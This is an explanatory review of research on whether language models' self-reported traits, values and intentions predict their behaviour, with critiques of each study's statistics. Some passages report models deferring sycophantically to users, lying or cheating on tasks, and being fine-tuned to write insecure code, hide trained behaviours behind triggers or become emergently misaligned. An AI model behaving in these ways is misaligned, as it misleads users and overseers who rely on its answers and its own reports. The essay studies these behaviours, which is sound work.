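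The number of cards a model chooses to turn over depends on arithmetic as well as on risk-taking. Suppose one of the 32 cards is bad, each good card earns 10 points and the bad one loses 100. After n good cards, 32 − n remain, and 31 − n of them are good. Turning over the next card raises the expected score if 10 × (31 − n) is more than 100, which holds when n is below 21. A player who only wants the highest expected score should therefore choose 21 cards (a 22nd makes no difference on average). A model that answers 30 may have miscalculated rather than shown a taste for risk, and an answer of 21 may only show that the model calculated correctly.

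The word task comes from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. People can't easily control differences of a fraction of a second in their reaction times. The text version records only the pairings, not reaction times, so a tuned model that has learned to avoid stereotypes can choose pairings that don't reflect them.

The confidence task produces two scores. The first, which Han and colleagues call "epistemic honesty", compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Models rate their confidence from 0 to 10, so a model with an average rating of 9 that gets 60% of its answers right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Half of the questions contain invented names or things, so a low rating is appropriate for those. The second score, "self-reflective honesty", measures the agreement between a model's first and second ratings.

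Neither is clearly a measure of honesty, since a person can be badly overconfident without lying. The calibration score also depends on knowledge. If two models always give a confidence of 9, but one is right 85% of the time and the other 55%, they score 5 and 35 even though they express confidence in the same way. A trait such as agreeableness could predict how honest a model is with users without predicting its calibration score.

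The conformity task adapts an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines. In this version, a single user disagrees with the model about a dilemma that has no agreed answer, and the model has to reply "yes" or "no". The task as described has no control run that repeats the question without the user's opinion. Some answers to a close dilemma would change anyway at a high sampling temperature, and the task counts these changes as conformity.

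### Counting the signs

Han and colleagues then fitted a regression for each model and each behavioural score, predicting the score from the self-reported traits across the model's runs. They compared the sign of each coefficient with the direction that human studies suggest. Extraverted people tend to take more risks, for example, so a positive coefficient for extraversion in the card task counts as a match. A model's agreement with the human pattern is the percentage of its coefficients that match, and guessing would produce 50%.

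Across all the models, about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in humans. Counting every association, significant or not, the share that matched the human direction ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. Among individual models, the share was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen3 235B result was clearly above chance.

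Six traits and five scores make 30 pairs, but research on humans gives no clear expectation for two of them. The percentages for the three models correspond to 18, 19 and 23 matches among the remaining 28. Tossing a coin 28 times would give at least 18 matches about 9% of the time, at least 19 about 4% of the time, and at least 23 less than once in 2,000 attempts. A result like Qwen3's would be unusual by chance even among 12 models. The coin toss is only a rough comparison, because the same runs produce all 28 signs and the traits rise and fall together.

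If self-reports and behaviour were unrelated, about 5% of the associations should have passed the usual threshold for significance, but 24% did. Either the two are related in some models, in directions that don't resemble the human ones, or the regressions treated the repeated runs as more independent than they were. A better summary of these figures is that self-reports don't predict behaviour in the way human studies would suggest, rather than that the two are unrelated.

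Counting only whether effects have the expected sign ignores their size. In a regression that pooled all 12 models, the coefficient linking self-regulation to risk-taking was 0.01, almost zero. Human studies suggest a negative relation, so this coefficient would count as a mismatch, just as a large positive one would.

A small human sample wouldn't score 100% either, although the paper's chart labels each model's shortfall as a "Gap to 100%". Suppose a psychologist tests 27 people on a trait and a task whose true correlation is .10, in the middle of the usual range for questionnaires and laboratory tasks. The sample correlation would have the right sign about 69% of the time, or 84% if the true correlation were .20. GPT-4o's 68% is therefore close to what correlations as weak as those found in people would produce, but it is also compatible with chance.

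Some of the expected directions are also questionable. Han and colleagues expect extraversion to be associated with more stereotyping, partly because extraverts may be more susceptible to social conformity. If the effect in humans is tiny or depends on the situation, a model that shows the opposite relationship doesn't differ much from people.

The second confidence score is also ambiguous. A high value means more consistent ratings in one appendix table but less consistent ratings in another. The researchers may have recoded the score between the plots and the regressions, but anyone repeating the analysis would need to check which coding was used, because reversing it reverses the sign of every coefficient for that score.

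### Variation within a model and between models

The biggest limitation is that the regressions use correlations within one model to test expectations about correlations between people. The expectations come from studies of different people, in which more extraverted people take more risks. The agreement score for GPT-4o comes from comparing GPT-4o with itself under different prompts, temperatures and repetitions. Very little can be inferred about one kind of correlation from the other.

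An example with three imaginary models shows how far self-reported traits can differ from behaviour. Under each of three system prompts, each model rates its own risk-taking from 1 to 5 and then plays a card game.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 10 cards | 2.0, 8 cards | 2.2, 6 cards | 2.0, 8 cards |
| B | 2.8, 18 cards | 3.0, 16 cards | 3.2, 14 cards | 3.0, 16 cards |
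| C | 3.8, 26 cards | 4.0, 24 cards | 4.2, 22 cards | 4.0, 24 cards |

Within each model, higher ratings go with fewer cards, with a correlation of −1. Across the models, the average rating and the average number of cards rise together, with a correlation of +1. A developer who wanted the most cautious of the three could therefore rely on the questionnaire alone, even though all three models would score 0% on the sign count. Pooling the nine runs gives a correlation of .90, which hides the negative relationship within each model. With other numbers, every model's correlation could have the same sign as the human one while the questionnaire scores put the models in the wrong order.

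Statisticians know this pattern well, and it occurs in people too. For example, people who exercise a lot have a lower resting heart rate than people who don't, but anyone's heart beats faster during exercise.

The within-model regressions also had little usable variation. Their random intercepts give each system prompt and each temperature its own baseline, which removes much of the variation that comes from the settings. Most of the remaining variation is between repetitions under the same settings. The questionnaire and the tasks use separate prompts, so a slightly higher openness score on a model's second repetition would not carry over to its second card game. Even a model with a very stable disposition could therefore produce regression signs that look random.

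Stable self-reports make this problem worse. In the first experiment, tuning made a model's answers less variable, but the second can only detect a link with behaviour if those answers vary. If a model rates itself 4 in all 27 runs, a regression can't relate that rating to its behaviour, even if the rating is accurate. Han and colleagues note that some models varied too little on a trait to assess the direction of its effect.

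Pooled regressions use more of the variation, but their results depend heavily on which models are included. In people, higher agreeableness is expected to go with more conformity. Among the six small models, it went with much less conformity (a coefficient of −10.46), while among the six large models it went with more (6.61). Both results were significant, but the coefficient for all 12 models together (0.91) was not. Larger models may be more like people in this respect, but the reversal is hard to interpret because a pooled regression can mix differences between models with changes within each model.

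Comparing one average per model would be closer to the human studies, but 12 models are too few. With 12, a correlation has to exceed about .58 to be significant, well above what psychologists expect between a trait and a laboratory task. The experiment therefore can't settle whether questionnaires rank models correctly, but it does give good reason not to assume that when a model's self-report changes from one ordinary prompt to another, its behaviour changes to match.

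Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and that their four tasks are a small sample of behaviour.

### Ranking models on sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models with each other, treating each as one individual and averaging its scores over five runs. They checked whether the models that scored high on a questionnaire also scored high on a related task. They studied attitudes and moral values instead of the Big Five.

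| Subject | Questionnaire | Behaviour | How the researchers scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Writing reference letters for men and women | Differences in the use of gender-stereotyped words |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users | Differences in how well off the neighbourhoods are |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Giving advice on realistic dilemmas | GPT-4o's judgement of which moral values the advice supports |

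These tasks resemble ordinary use much more than the card game does. In the housing task, for example, two users who differ only in race write the same request, and the model picks from a fixed list of 20 neighbourhoods in each city.

The researchers first checked reliability by counting how many answers stayed the same after a change to the prompt. When they paraphrased the items, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. Most models also kept at least 75% of their answers when a question mark replaced the colon at the end of the prompt. Reversing the answer options changed many more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism questionnaire.

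Scores on the questionnaires nevertheless correlated in the expected ways. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of .47. Models that endorsed authority more strongly tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (.43), and models that endorsed fairness more strongly tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−.37). Serapio-García and colleagues similarly found that a model's answers to one personality questionnaire are a fair guide to its answers to another.

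None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. Correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour on the matching tasks were weakly positive or negative, and for sexism and racism they were negative, ranging from weak to strong. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire, but its letters for female candidates contained many words about warmth and generosity, which can count against a candidate for a senior job. Larger models within a family tended to score better on the racism questionnaire but show more racial bias in their recommendations.

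Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. This would explain why the two measures don't match. It could even explain why they are inversely related, if the developers with the most thorough safety training also make the models with the most bias in subtler tasks. The housing result may also arise because large models have learned more about American cities. A small model that can't distinguish a rich neighbourhood from a poor one will look fair because it recommends neighbourhoods more or less at random to everybody.

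Comparing models with one another is the right way to test whether a questionnaire can rank them, but the sample here is small. One model, Centaur, couldn't follow the task instructions, which left 16 for the comparison with behaviour. With 16 models, a rank correlation must be beyond about ±.50 to be significant. The weak correlations could therefore be consistent with a modest positive relationship of the kind found in people, while the strong negative ones are harder to dismiss. Several models also come from the same family (four sizes of Gemma 3 and four of Qwen 2.5), so the sample contains fewer than 16 independent cases.

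Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used a much larger sample in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models questionnaires and behavioural tasks on personality and risk preference, and compared the results with large human samples. Fifty-six is slightly more than the roughly 50 models Contreras considers necessary to detect a correlation of .40, but too few to detect one of .20. They conclude that the profiles are mostly a product of the measurement. If so, it is misleading to say that models misdescribe their dispositions, because the scores don't capture a disposition.

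### Written scenarios in place of behaviour

Jung and colleagues see their result as part of a pattern. They cite other work that found a mismatch between self-reports and behaviour, including that of Han and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues (2025). But some studies of this kind only ask models to choose between written descriptions of actions, which is closer to self-report than to behaviour.

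*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tests reported values against behaviour on a large scale. It turns 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice, in areas such as work and money, into 15,000 questions with four possible actions each. Each action expresses a different one of the ten basic human values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include security, achievement and benevolence. The paper reports a gap between the morality that models endorse and the actions they select.

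Real posts make the situations more varied and natural than a laboratory game, but forced choices are harder to compare with ratings. A model can rate all ten values as very important, but when it has to choose one action, choosing security means passing over three other values. Its ratings and choices would therefore disagree somewhat even if it applied the same priorities throughout. Researchers can reduce the problem by subtracting each model's average rating from its rating of each value, which leaves only the relative importance of the values.

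Ai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, built an earlier test in which each scenario matches one questionnaire item. They took 180 statements from two Big Five questionnaires and a third based on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types. Sixteen people described a situation from their own lives for each statement, with one action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. The researchers condensed these into one scenario per statement, and ten reviewers checked the statement-scenario pairs.

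Models rated the statements from 1 to 7, then indicated on another seven-point scale which of the two actions applied to them. Only five of the 12 models gave answers usable and reliable enough to analyse. Sixteen people also completed both parts.

| | Rank correlation | Pairs of answers within one point |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | .23 | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | .19 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | .56 | 79% |
| Vicuna 13B | .07 | 53% |
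| Vicuna 33B | .06 | 52% |
| People, average | .78 | 85% |
| People, lowest score | .66 | 74% |

Two random answers on a seven-point scale fall within one point of each other about 39% of the time, so the four weaker models did only a little better than chance. GPT-4 was much closer to the human respondents. Its correlation was lower than every person's, but its share of matching pairs was within the human range. This could mean that consistency improves with a model's general ability. However, one strong model is weak evidence for a trend, and Jung and colleagues' results on racism suggest the opposite.

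These correlations also differ from those in the other experiments because Ai and colleagues calculated each one across the 180 pairs of answers from a single model or person. A high value means the respondent rates general statements and concrete examples of them similarly. It doesn't show that the questionnaire can rank models, or that a model's behaviour follows its self-report from one prompt to the next.

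The same caution applies to the human average of .78. It is far above the 0 to .20 that psychologists find when they compare questionnaires with laboratory tasks, mainly because each scenario restates a questionnaire item in more detail. The size of the correlation may therefore depend largely on how closely the question matches the act. In a 2026 follow-up to *The Personality Illusion*, members of the same group tested this by asking models about the specific thing they were about to do.

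## Asking about a specific behaviour, in the same or a separate conversation

In the June 2026 follow-up, Kocielnik and colleagues argue that the earlier test may have been too hard, since broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too. The earlier experiment also put the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations, so a model's answers about itself weren't in its context during the tasks. In the new experiment, some questions are about the act itself, and in some runs the model's answers stay in its context during the task.

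### The Theory of Planned Behavior

The more specific questions come from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, three things influence a person's intention to act. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), which applies the theory to language models, describes them as attitude (how favourably the person views the act), subjective norm (the social pressure they feel to do it) and perceived behavioural control (how easy or difficult they expect it to be). In people, intention correlates at about .49 with attitude, .43 with perceived control and .34 with subjective norm.

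A question about a specific behaviour should specify a target, an action, a context and a time. "I see myself as someone who is cautious" specifies none of them. The matching item for the card game begins "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently", then names the Columbia Card Task and "the next 20 rounds". The model reads a short description of the game before answering. The questionnaire has 13 such items for each task, which the model rates from 1 to 7.

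### Eleven models, four tasks

Kocielnik and colleagues gave this questionnaire and the BFI to 11 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models. They reused the four tasks from *The Personality Illusion* (cards, word association, confidence and conformity) and varied three things:

- the questionnaire (intentions or Big Five)
- whether the task followed in the same conversation or in a new one
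- what differed between a model's runs (either the system prompt, temperature and random seed, or a persona prompt)

The intention questionnaire asks about one of two policies for each task. In the card game, the policy is either loss-averse or gain-seeking play. In the conformity task, it is either using independent judgement or deferring to the user when uncertain. In word association, it is either unbiased categorisation or fast, intuitive categorisation, and in the confidence task it is either giving calibrated confidence ratings or keeping the ratings stable. The behavioural score is how well the model's behaviour fits the policy it was asked about, so turning over few cards scores high after questions about loss-averse play and low after questions about gain-seeking play.

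With 27 combinations of settings and two policies, each model had about 54 runs per task. The researchers calculated a correlation for each model across these runs (60 with personas), then averaged the correlations over the models:

| Task (scale) | Same conversation, varied settings | Same conversation, personas | Separate conversations, varied settings | Separate conversations, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
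| Confidence (attitude) | .67 | .53 | .53 | .38 |
| Conformity (intention) | .47 | .41 | −.07 | .09 |
| Card game (intention) | .22 | .13 | .12 | .10 |
| Word association (intention) | −.59 | −.64 | −.66 | −.63 |

In a shared conversation with varied settings, the overall average correlation was .25, or .40 excluding word association. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that .40 is within the range found between people's intentions and their behaviour, although the human correlations are calculated across people and these are calculated within each model.

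The table also gives the better of two scales for conformity and the card game. The scales that the researchers considered most relevant in theory gave same-conversation correlations of .19 for conformity (subjective norm) and .14 for the card game (perceived control).

### Why the Big Five failed

The BFI did much worse in the same conditions. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Chance would produce about four significant results. For each of the confidence, conformity and card tasks, the best Big Five correlation was .06 or .07.

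Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the intention questionnaire by design. The intention questionnaire names the strategy that the behavioural score is based on, while the BFI names no strategy. They reasonably treat this specificity as what they are testing, but the experiment therefore doesn't separate asking about a specific act from suggesting a specific strategy.

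The Big Five scores also had very little stable variation that could correlate with behaviour. When a model answered the BFI again under the same settings in another conversation, the differences between settings mostly did not reappear. The two sets of answers correlated at between .01 and .10, depending on the trait. The researchers argue that measurement noise can't explain the Big Five result because the scales' alphas were acceptable for most models, but a good alpha doesn't mean that a score is repeatable. An openness score that goes up in one run and down in the next for no stable reason can't reveal a stable link with anything.

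Personas provide a better test because they made openness scores much more repeatable (.61 with personas, .01 without). With personas, openness correlated at .21 with risk-taking when both were measured in the same conversation, about as much as psychologists would expect in people. This was one of several comparisons, so it is only weak evidence.

The results also look different when models are compared with each other. Models that rated themselves higher in neuroticism took fewer risks on average, as the theory predicts (a standardised coefficient of .63), but models that rated themselves as more open showed more bias, the opposite of the prediction. For the intention questionnaire, only one of the seven between-model coefficients was significant (.24, for the card game). Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports could be useful for choosing between models, but 11 models are too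 few to establish that for either questionnaire.

### Stable disposition or priming

A model's answers could match its behaviour because training gave it a stable disposition that shapes both. Similarly, someone who hates losing money will say so when asked about gambling and also place small bets.

The match could also come from priming, where the answer itself influences the behaviour. If a model has just given a 7 to a statement about using independent judgement, that statement and its answer are still in its context when a user disagrees with the model.

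Separate conversations help distinguish these explanations. When the model's earlier answers aren't in its context, priming should disappear, but a stable disposition should still affect both measures.

For conformity, the correlation fell from .47 to −.07. The models described themselves fairly similarly in the two kinds of conversation (a correlation of .59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−.02). They changed their answer to match the user's 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation, 43% of the time after questions about deferring, and almost never after questions about independent judgement. A safety test that asked a model about its independence and then measured conformity in the same conversation would make the model look far less sycophantic than it usually is.

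Filling in almost any questionnaire seems to change what a model does next, at least in these two tasks. The BFI, which mentions neither policy, lowered the rate of deferring from 55% to 17% and raised the average number of cards turned over from 8.9 to 13.2. Questions about deferring also lowered the rate. If priming simply made models adopt whatever policy they had just read about, these questions would have raised it.

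The confidence task has the best evidence for a stable disposition, since its average correlation only fell from .67 to .53. But the .53 depends heavily on three models: Llama 3.3 70B (.97), Qwen3 235B (.95) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (.86). Seven of the other eight had correlations of .15 or less. The researchers averaged the correlations using Fisher's z-transformation, a standard method that gives extra weight to values near 1. The plain average is about .34.

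In the card game, the correlation fell from .22 to .12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66) kept a clearly positive average in separate conversations. Qwen3 235B's average fell from .72 to −.14.

A model's self-report may still match its behaviour when the two are tested in separate conversations, but this doesn't prove that the disposition is broad. The conversations share a system prompt, and the task is the one the questionnaire described. The match could hold only for how the model rates its confidence in trivia answers.

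### Adding personas

The link may have disappeared because changes in temperature or system prompt don't give a model much of an identity. The researchers tested this with persona prompts, using 30 short descriptions from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented characters. The descriptions included "A former Olympic discus thrower" and "A bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians".

The personas made self-reports more repeatable, and not only for openness. The correlation between intention scores in the two kinds of conversation rose from .53 to .67. But the models whose self-reports had failed to predict behaviour in separate conversations still failed to do so with personas, and the two successful models did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from .65 to .40 and Llama 3.3 70B from .66 to .50.

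Kocielnik and colleagues see a risk for companies that give their chatbots characters, because a model may describe itself differently in each role without behaving differently. The warning is sensible, but these personas were a weak test of it. Most of them give a job or a hobby, such as discus throwing, that doesn't imply how many cards to turn over. A persona explicitly describing a reckless gambler might have changed both measures.

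### How the two policies shape the correlations

Each correlation is easy to misread because it combines runs about two different policies. Suppose a model always rates unbiased categorisation 6 and intuitive categorisation 2, and produces the same stereotyped word pairs every time. Its behaviour might score .1 for fit with the unbiased policy and .9 for fit with the intuitive one. The higher rating then goes with the lower score, so the correlation is −1, even though the model's ratings and behaviour never change.

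The actual data for word association, conformity and confidence resemble this example. Kocielnik and colleagues note that the points in their scatter plots form two separate clusters, one for each policy, instead of a continuous trend. A simpler reading of the −.59 for word association is that models endorse fairness and still produce stereotyped pairs. Because the points split this way, the correlation doesn't show that a model becomes more biased the more strongly it intends to be fair. The models' behaviour in this task was almost identical in the two kinds of conversation (r = .98).

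The researchers ran a check that deals with part of this problem. For each combination of settings, they subtracted a model's rating of one policy from its rating of the other, did the same for its behaviour, and correlated the differences. A positive correlation means that the higher a model rates one policy relative to the other, the further its behaviour shifts towards that policy. For the card game, the correlation rose from .22 to .46. For conformity, it disappeared (−.02), and for word association it changed from strongly negative to weakly positive (.16). The check doesn't work for the confidence task because that task's two policies aren't opposites.

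So the card game provides the best evidence that the strength of an intention matches the size of a change in behaviour, even though it had the weakest of the three positive correlations. But the questions and the game were in the same conversation, so priming could still explain the result. Models turned over an average of 18.9 cards after questions about gain-seeking play and 8.1 after questions about loss-averse play, compared with 8.9 when they hadn't seen any questions.

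### Whether a negative correlation counts as support

Kocielnik and colleagues count the negative correlations for word association as support for the theory, because people who are trying hard to suppress a bias sometimes state attitudes that differ from their implicit associations. Counting these, they report that 41 of 77 correlations were significant and in the expected direction.

Eight of the 41 are negative correlations for word association. The other 33 come from the remaining three tasks, which also had nine significant correlations in the wrong direction. Thirty-three is still far more than chance would produce, so the main finding for shared conversations doesn't depend on counting the eight.

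But the prediction of a negative correlation is weakly supported. The researchers say that in humans, stated attitudes and implicit associations usually correlate positively, at about .15 to .25, and only occasionally negatively. They also describe word association as a control task, where answers to questions about intentions shouldn't predict the results because the associations aren't deliberate. That would imply a correlation near zero rather than −.59. And without reaction times, it isn't clear that the text version measures anything implicit.

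The choice matters more for their account of which links survive in separate conversations. They compared how much a change of policy moved the self-reports with how much it moved the behaviour, and found that this ratio ranked the four tasks in the same order as the strength of the surviving correlations. The orders match only if −.66 counts as the strongest correlation. If the signs are kept, the rank correlation between the two orders drops from 1 to −.2. Both figures are weak evidence because they are based on only four tasks.

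### Why models differed so much

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average in shared conversations (.75) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the lowest (−.53), although the same company made both. Their results on the word association task were almost the same (−.97 and −.95) and lower both averages, even though the researchers count these values as support elsewhere. Without that task, the averages are about .90 for Haiku and −.37 for Sonnet.

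Most of the remaining difference comes from the confidence task, where Haiku's correlation was .97 and Sonnet's was −.73. When the data form two clusters, the correlation is strongly positive if the model prefers the policy that its behaviour fits better, and strongly negative if it prefers the other one. The 54 runs then contain little more information than a single comparison. Sonnet's average in separate conversations was .10, so its −.53 isn't evidence that it reliably does the opposite of what it says.

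Some models may also not have treated the questions as people do. The attitude ratings from GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B were only weakly related to the intentions they stated, and the researchers advise caution about both models.

### Reports of trained-in behaviour

Fine-tuning experiments provide separate evidence that models can sometimes describe their own tendencies correctly without any examples in the conversation. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to behave in particular ways, such as choosing risky gambles. When asked how they decide between two lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training never included descriptions of their behaviour.

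In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) replicated this in three settings. They trained one model to prefer gambling on a large reward over taking a smaller guaranteed one, another to write insecure code, and others to steer a conversation so that the other player says a secret word. Then they asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The models described the trained behaviour correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 85% about code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words.

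These results came from a minimal add-on to a single layer of each model. Adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity had nearly the same effect. This looks like a common cause of the kind that Kocielnik and colleagues propose, since one internal change affects both what a model does and what it says about itself. But it may not require much self-knowledge, because a change that makes a model favour risk in general could also make it answer "risk" when asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

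Other models have reported more complicated tendencies. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly chosen weights, such as how much natural light matters relative to quiet when choosing a flat. The models could report these weights accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate, including those about decisions they hadn't learned through fine-tuning. This result is harder to explain by a general push towards one word.

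Self-reports can also follow later changes in a model. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 became harmful after fine-tuning and rated themselves as more harmful. Their self-ratings improved after training meant to undo the damage, but the smaller versions were still more harmful than they reported.

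But training a behaviour into a model doesn't always enable it to report the behaviour. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. The model's compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for stating the constraint when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The failure was specific to listing the constraints on request, and other self-reports held up better. Self-reports also get worse when a behaviour appears only after a particular trigger, according to research cited in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026).

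Reporting a trained-in behaviour is easier than reporting a trait. Researchers usually train a model to have one strong tendency, then ask about it in almost the same terms as the training examples. Traits are usually weaker and much broader, so to report one accurately, a model trained on lotteries would also have to be right about its risk-taking in card games and financial advice. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the internal changes for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, which suggests separate tendencies rather than one general trait such as recklessness. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also points out that fine-tuning shows which kinds of self-report researchers can create, not which ones a model has without it.

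### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models without such training, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They used nine evaluations of specific behaviours, including giving in to pressure, lying and cheating on tasks, and asked each model to predict how often it would behave that way in different situations. In one evaluation, a user challenges a model's correct answers to exam questions, and the model predicts how often it will back down in each academic subject. A good prediction correctly ranks the subjects by how often the model backs down.

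The average correlation between predictions and behaviour was .04 when models read only a description of the situation and .24 when they saw the exact questions. So asking about a specific behaviour helps, but much less than the results from shared conversations suggest.

In the most informative comparison, Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question, asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave. The answers predicted a model's behaviour as well (.28) as its answers about itself. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did slightly better, at .35. The models' answers apparently contain some information about how AI systems tend to behave, but little about how they differ from one another.

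Asking about "you" did lower the rates that models gave for harmful behaviours, by about 15 percentage points compared with asking about AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never back down from a correct answer in any subject.

Unlike the test by Kocielnik and colleagues, this one measures whether a model knows which situations bring out a behaviour. A model could fail it while correctly reporting that it is more easily swayed than most. Some evaluations also left little for a model to know about itself in particular, because models largely agreed on which exam subjects were hard. But self-reports did no better than generic ones even when the average included evaluations on which models differed a great deal.

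Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviours in the training data but did not broadly improve at predicting others. The training also changed the behaviour itself, so the models' predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

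## Questionnaires rewritten for language models

Self-reports might also predict behaviour poorly because psychologists wrote the questionnaires for people. This possibility led Sühr and colleagues to call for tests designed for AI systems. If the problem is the format, in which models rate their agreement with general statements, researchers can keep the Big Five traits and ask about concrete situations instead. If the traits themselves don't suit models, researchers have to find out how models differ from each other and write items about those differences.

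### Everyday situations with four answers

TRAIT, the test introduced in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, replaces questionnaire items with multiple-choice questions about everyday scenarios. Its developers used GPT-4 to expand the 71 items of the BFI and the Short Dark Triad into 1,600 more specific descriptions. For each description, they drew 20 everyday situations at random from a large database of common-sense knowledge. GPT-4 then chose the five most relevant and wrote a scenario around each. Each of the resulting 8,000 questions has four possible answers, two that suit someone high in the trait and two that suit someone low in it.

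For example, the item "I'm outgoing and sociable" first becomes a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones, and then a scenario in which a user walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful. The model can recommend walking alone, continuing to walk with friends, taking up a quiet hobby, or inviting a new friend to a mindfulness class. The researchers read its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the four option letters, averaged over two orders of the options.

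This format reduces refusals and sensitivity to option order. When eight models could answer freely, they refused 54% of the BFI items on average, but only 3% of TRAIT's Big Five questions. Changing the order of the options altered 62% of answers to the BFI and 34% of those to TRAIT. Paraphrasing the questions altered about a quarter of the answers on each test.

But choosing an option in a written scenario is closer to self-report than to behaviour. In a real conversation, the model has no set of four answers to choose from. It might ask why the user started inviting friends, or list the pros and cons without recommending anything. The scenario also asks for advice, and a quiet walk is sensible advice for someone who wants peace, however outgoing the adviser is. Two psychology professionals identified options as high or low in the trait with 97.5% accuracy, so the options represent the traits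 clearly, and a model can presumably tell them apart too.

TRAIT's scores are more stable than those of the BFI, but it isn't clear that they predict behaviour any better, because its developers checked validity partly by telling models to have a trait and seeing whether the score changed. They left open-ended conversations to future research.

The scores also depend heavily on the situation. For 53% of the extraversion descriptions, models chose the extraverted answer in two or three of the five scenarios, a split that coin tosses would produce 62.5% of the time. Answers on narcissism were much more consistent. For 61% of those descriptions, models gave the same kind of answer in all five scenarios.

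Changing the format can reverse a finding. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models describe themselves as more open than base models do on the BFI. On TRAIT, tuned models scored lower on openness than base models (56 against 68 out of 100). A model can easily call itself curious and still recommend the conventional option, but the format may not be the only reason for the reversal, because the two studies used different models.

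*GenPT*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, replaces self-report entirely with adapted projective tests, in which people describe inkblots, tell stories about ambiguous pictures or complete sentences. The materials are new, so models can't have memorised them. The model tells a story instead of describing itself, but researchers still have to show that their interpretation of the story predicts the model's behaviour elsewhere.

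### The probability of a realistic reply

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares questionnaire scores with replies to 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. Each query has five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and completed short questionnaires about their personality and values. A reply counts as agreeable if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least .30 with people's agreeableness scores.

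The researchers calculated how likely each of eight open-weight models was to write each reply. A trait's score is the average log-probability of its replies, so a model doesn't have to describe itself or pick a letter. They then ranked the Big Five traits and Schwartz's ten values separately within each model and compared these rankings with those from questionnaires.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
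|---|---|
| Values: 40-item and 21-item questionnaires | .74 |
| Values: 40-item questionnaire and replies | .31 |
| Big Five: 44-item and 10-item questionnaires | .77 |
| Big Five: 44-item questionnaire and replies | .26 |
| Big Five: 10-item questionnaire and replies | .11 |

These correlations show whether a model that rates itself higher on agreeableness than on openness also favours agreeable replies over open ones. They don't show whether a questionnaire can rank different models. Each model's correlation is also very noisy because it is based on only five ranked traits. For the 44-item questionnaire, the correlations range from −.50 to .90.

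Some of the mismatch could come from the scoring. Each extra token lowers the log-probability, so a 40-token reply scores about twice as far below zero as an equally predictable 20-token reply. A trait with long replies would therefore rank low in every model. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores per token, and the questionnaires still agreed significantly better with each other than with the replies. A reply could also be likely because its phrasing is common, regardless of the trait it expresses. Human participants, however, identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles, so the two methods agreed to some extent in people.

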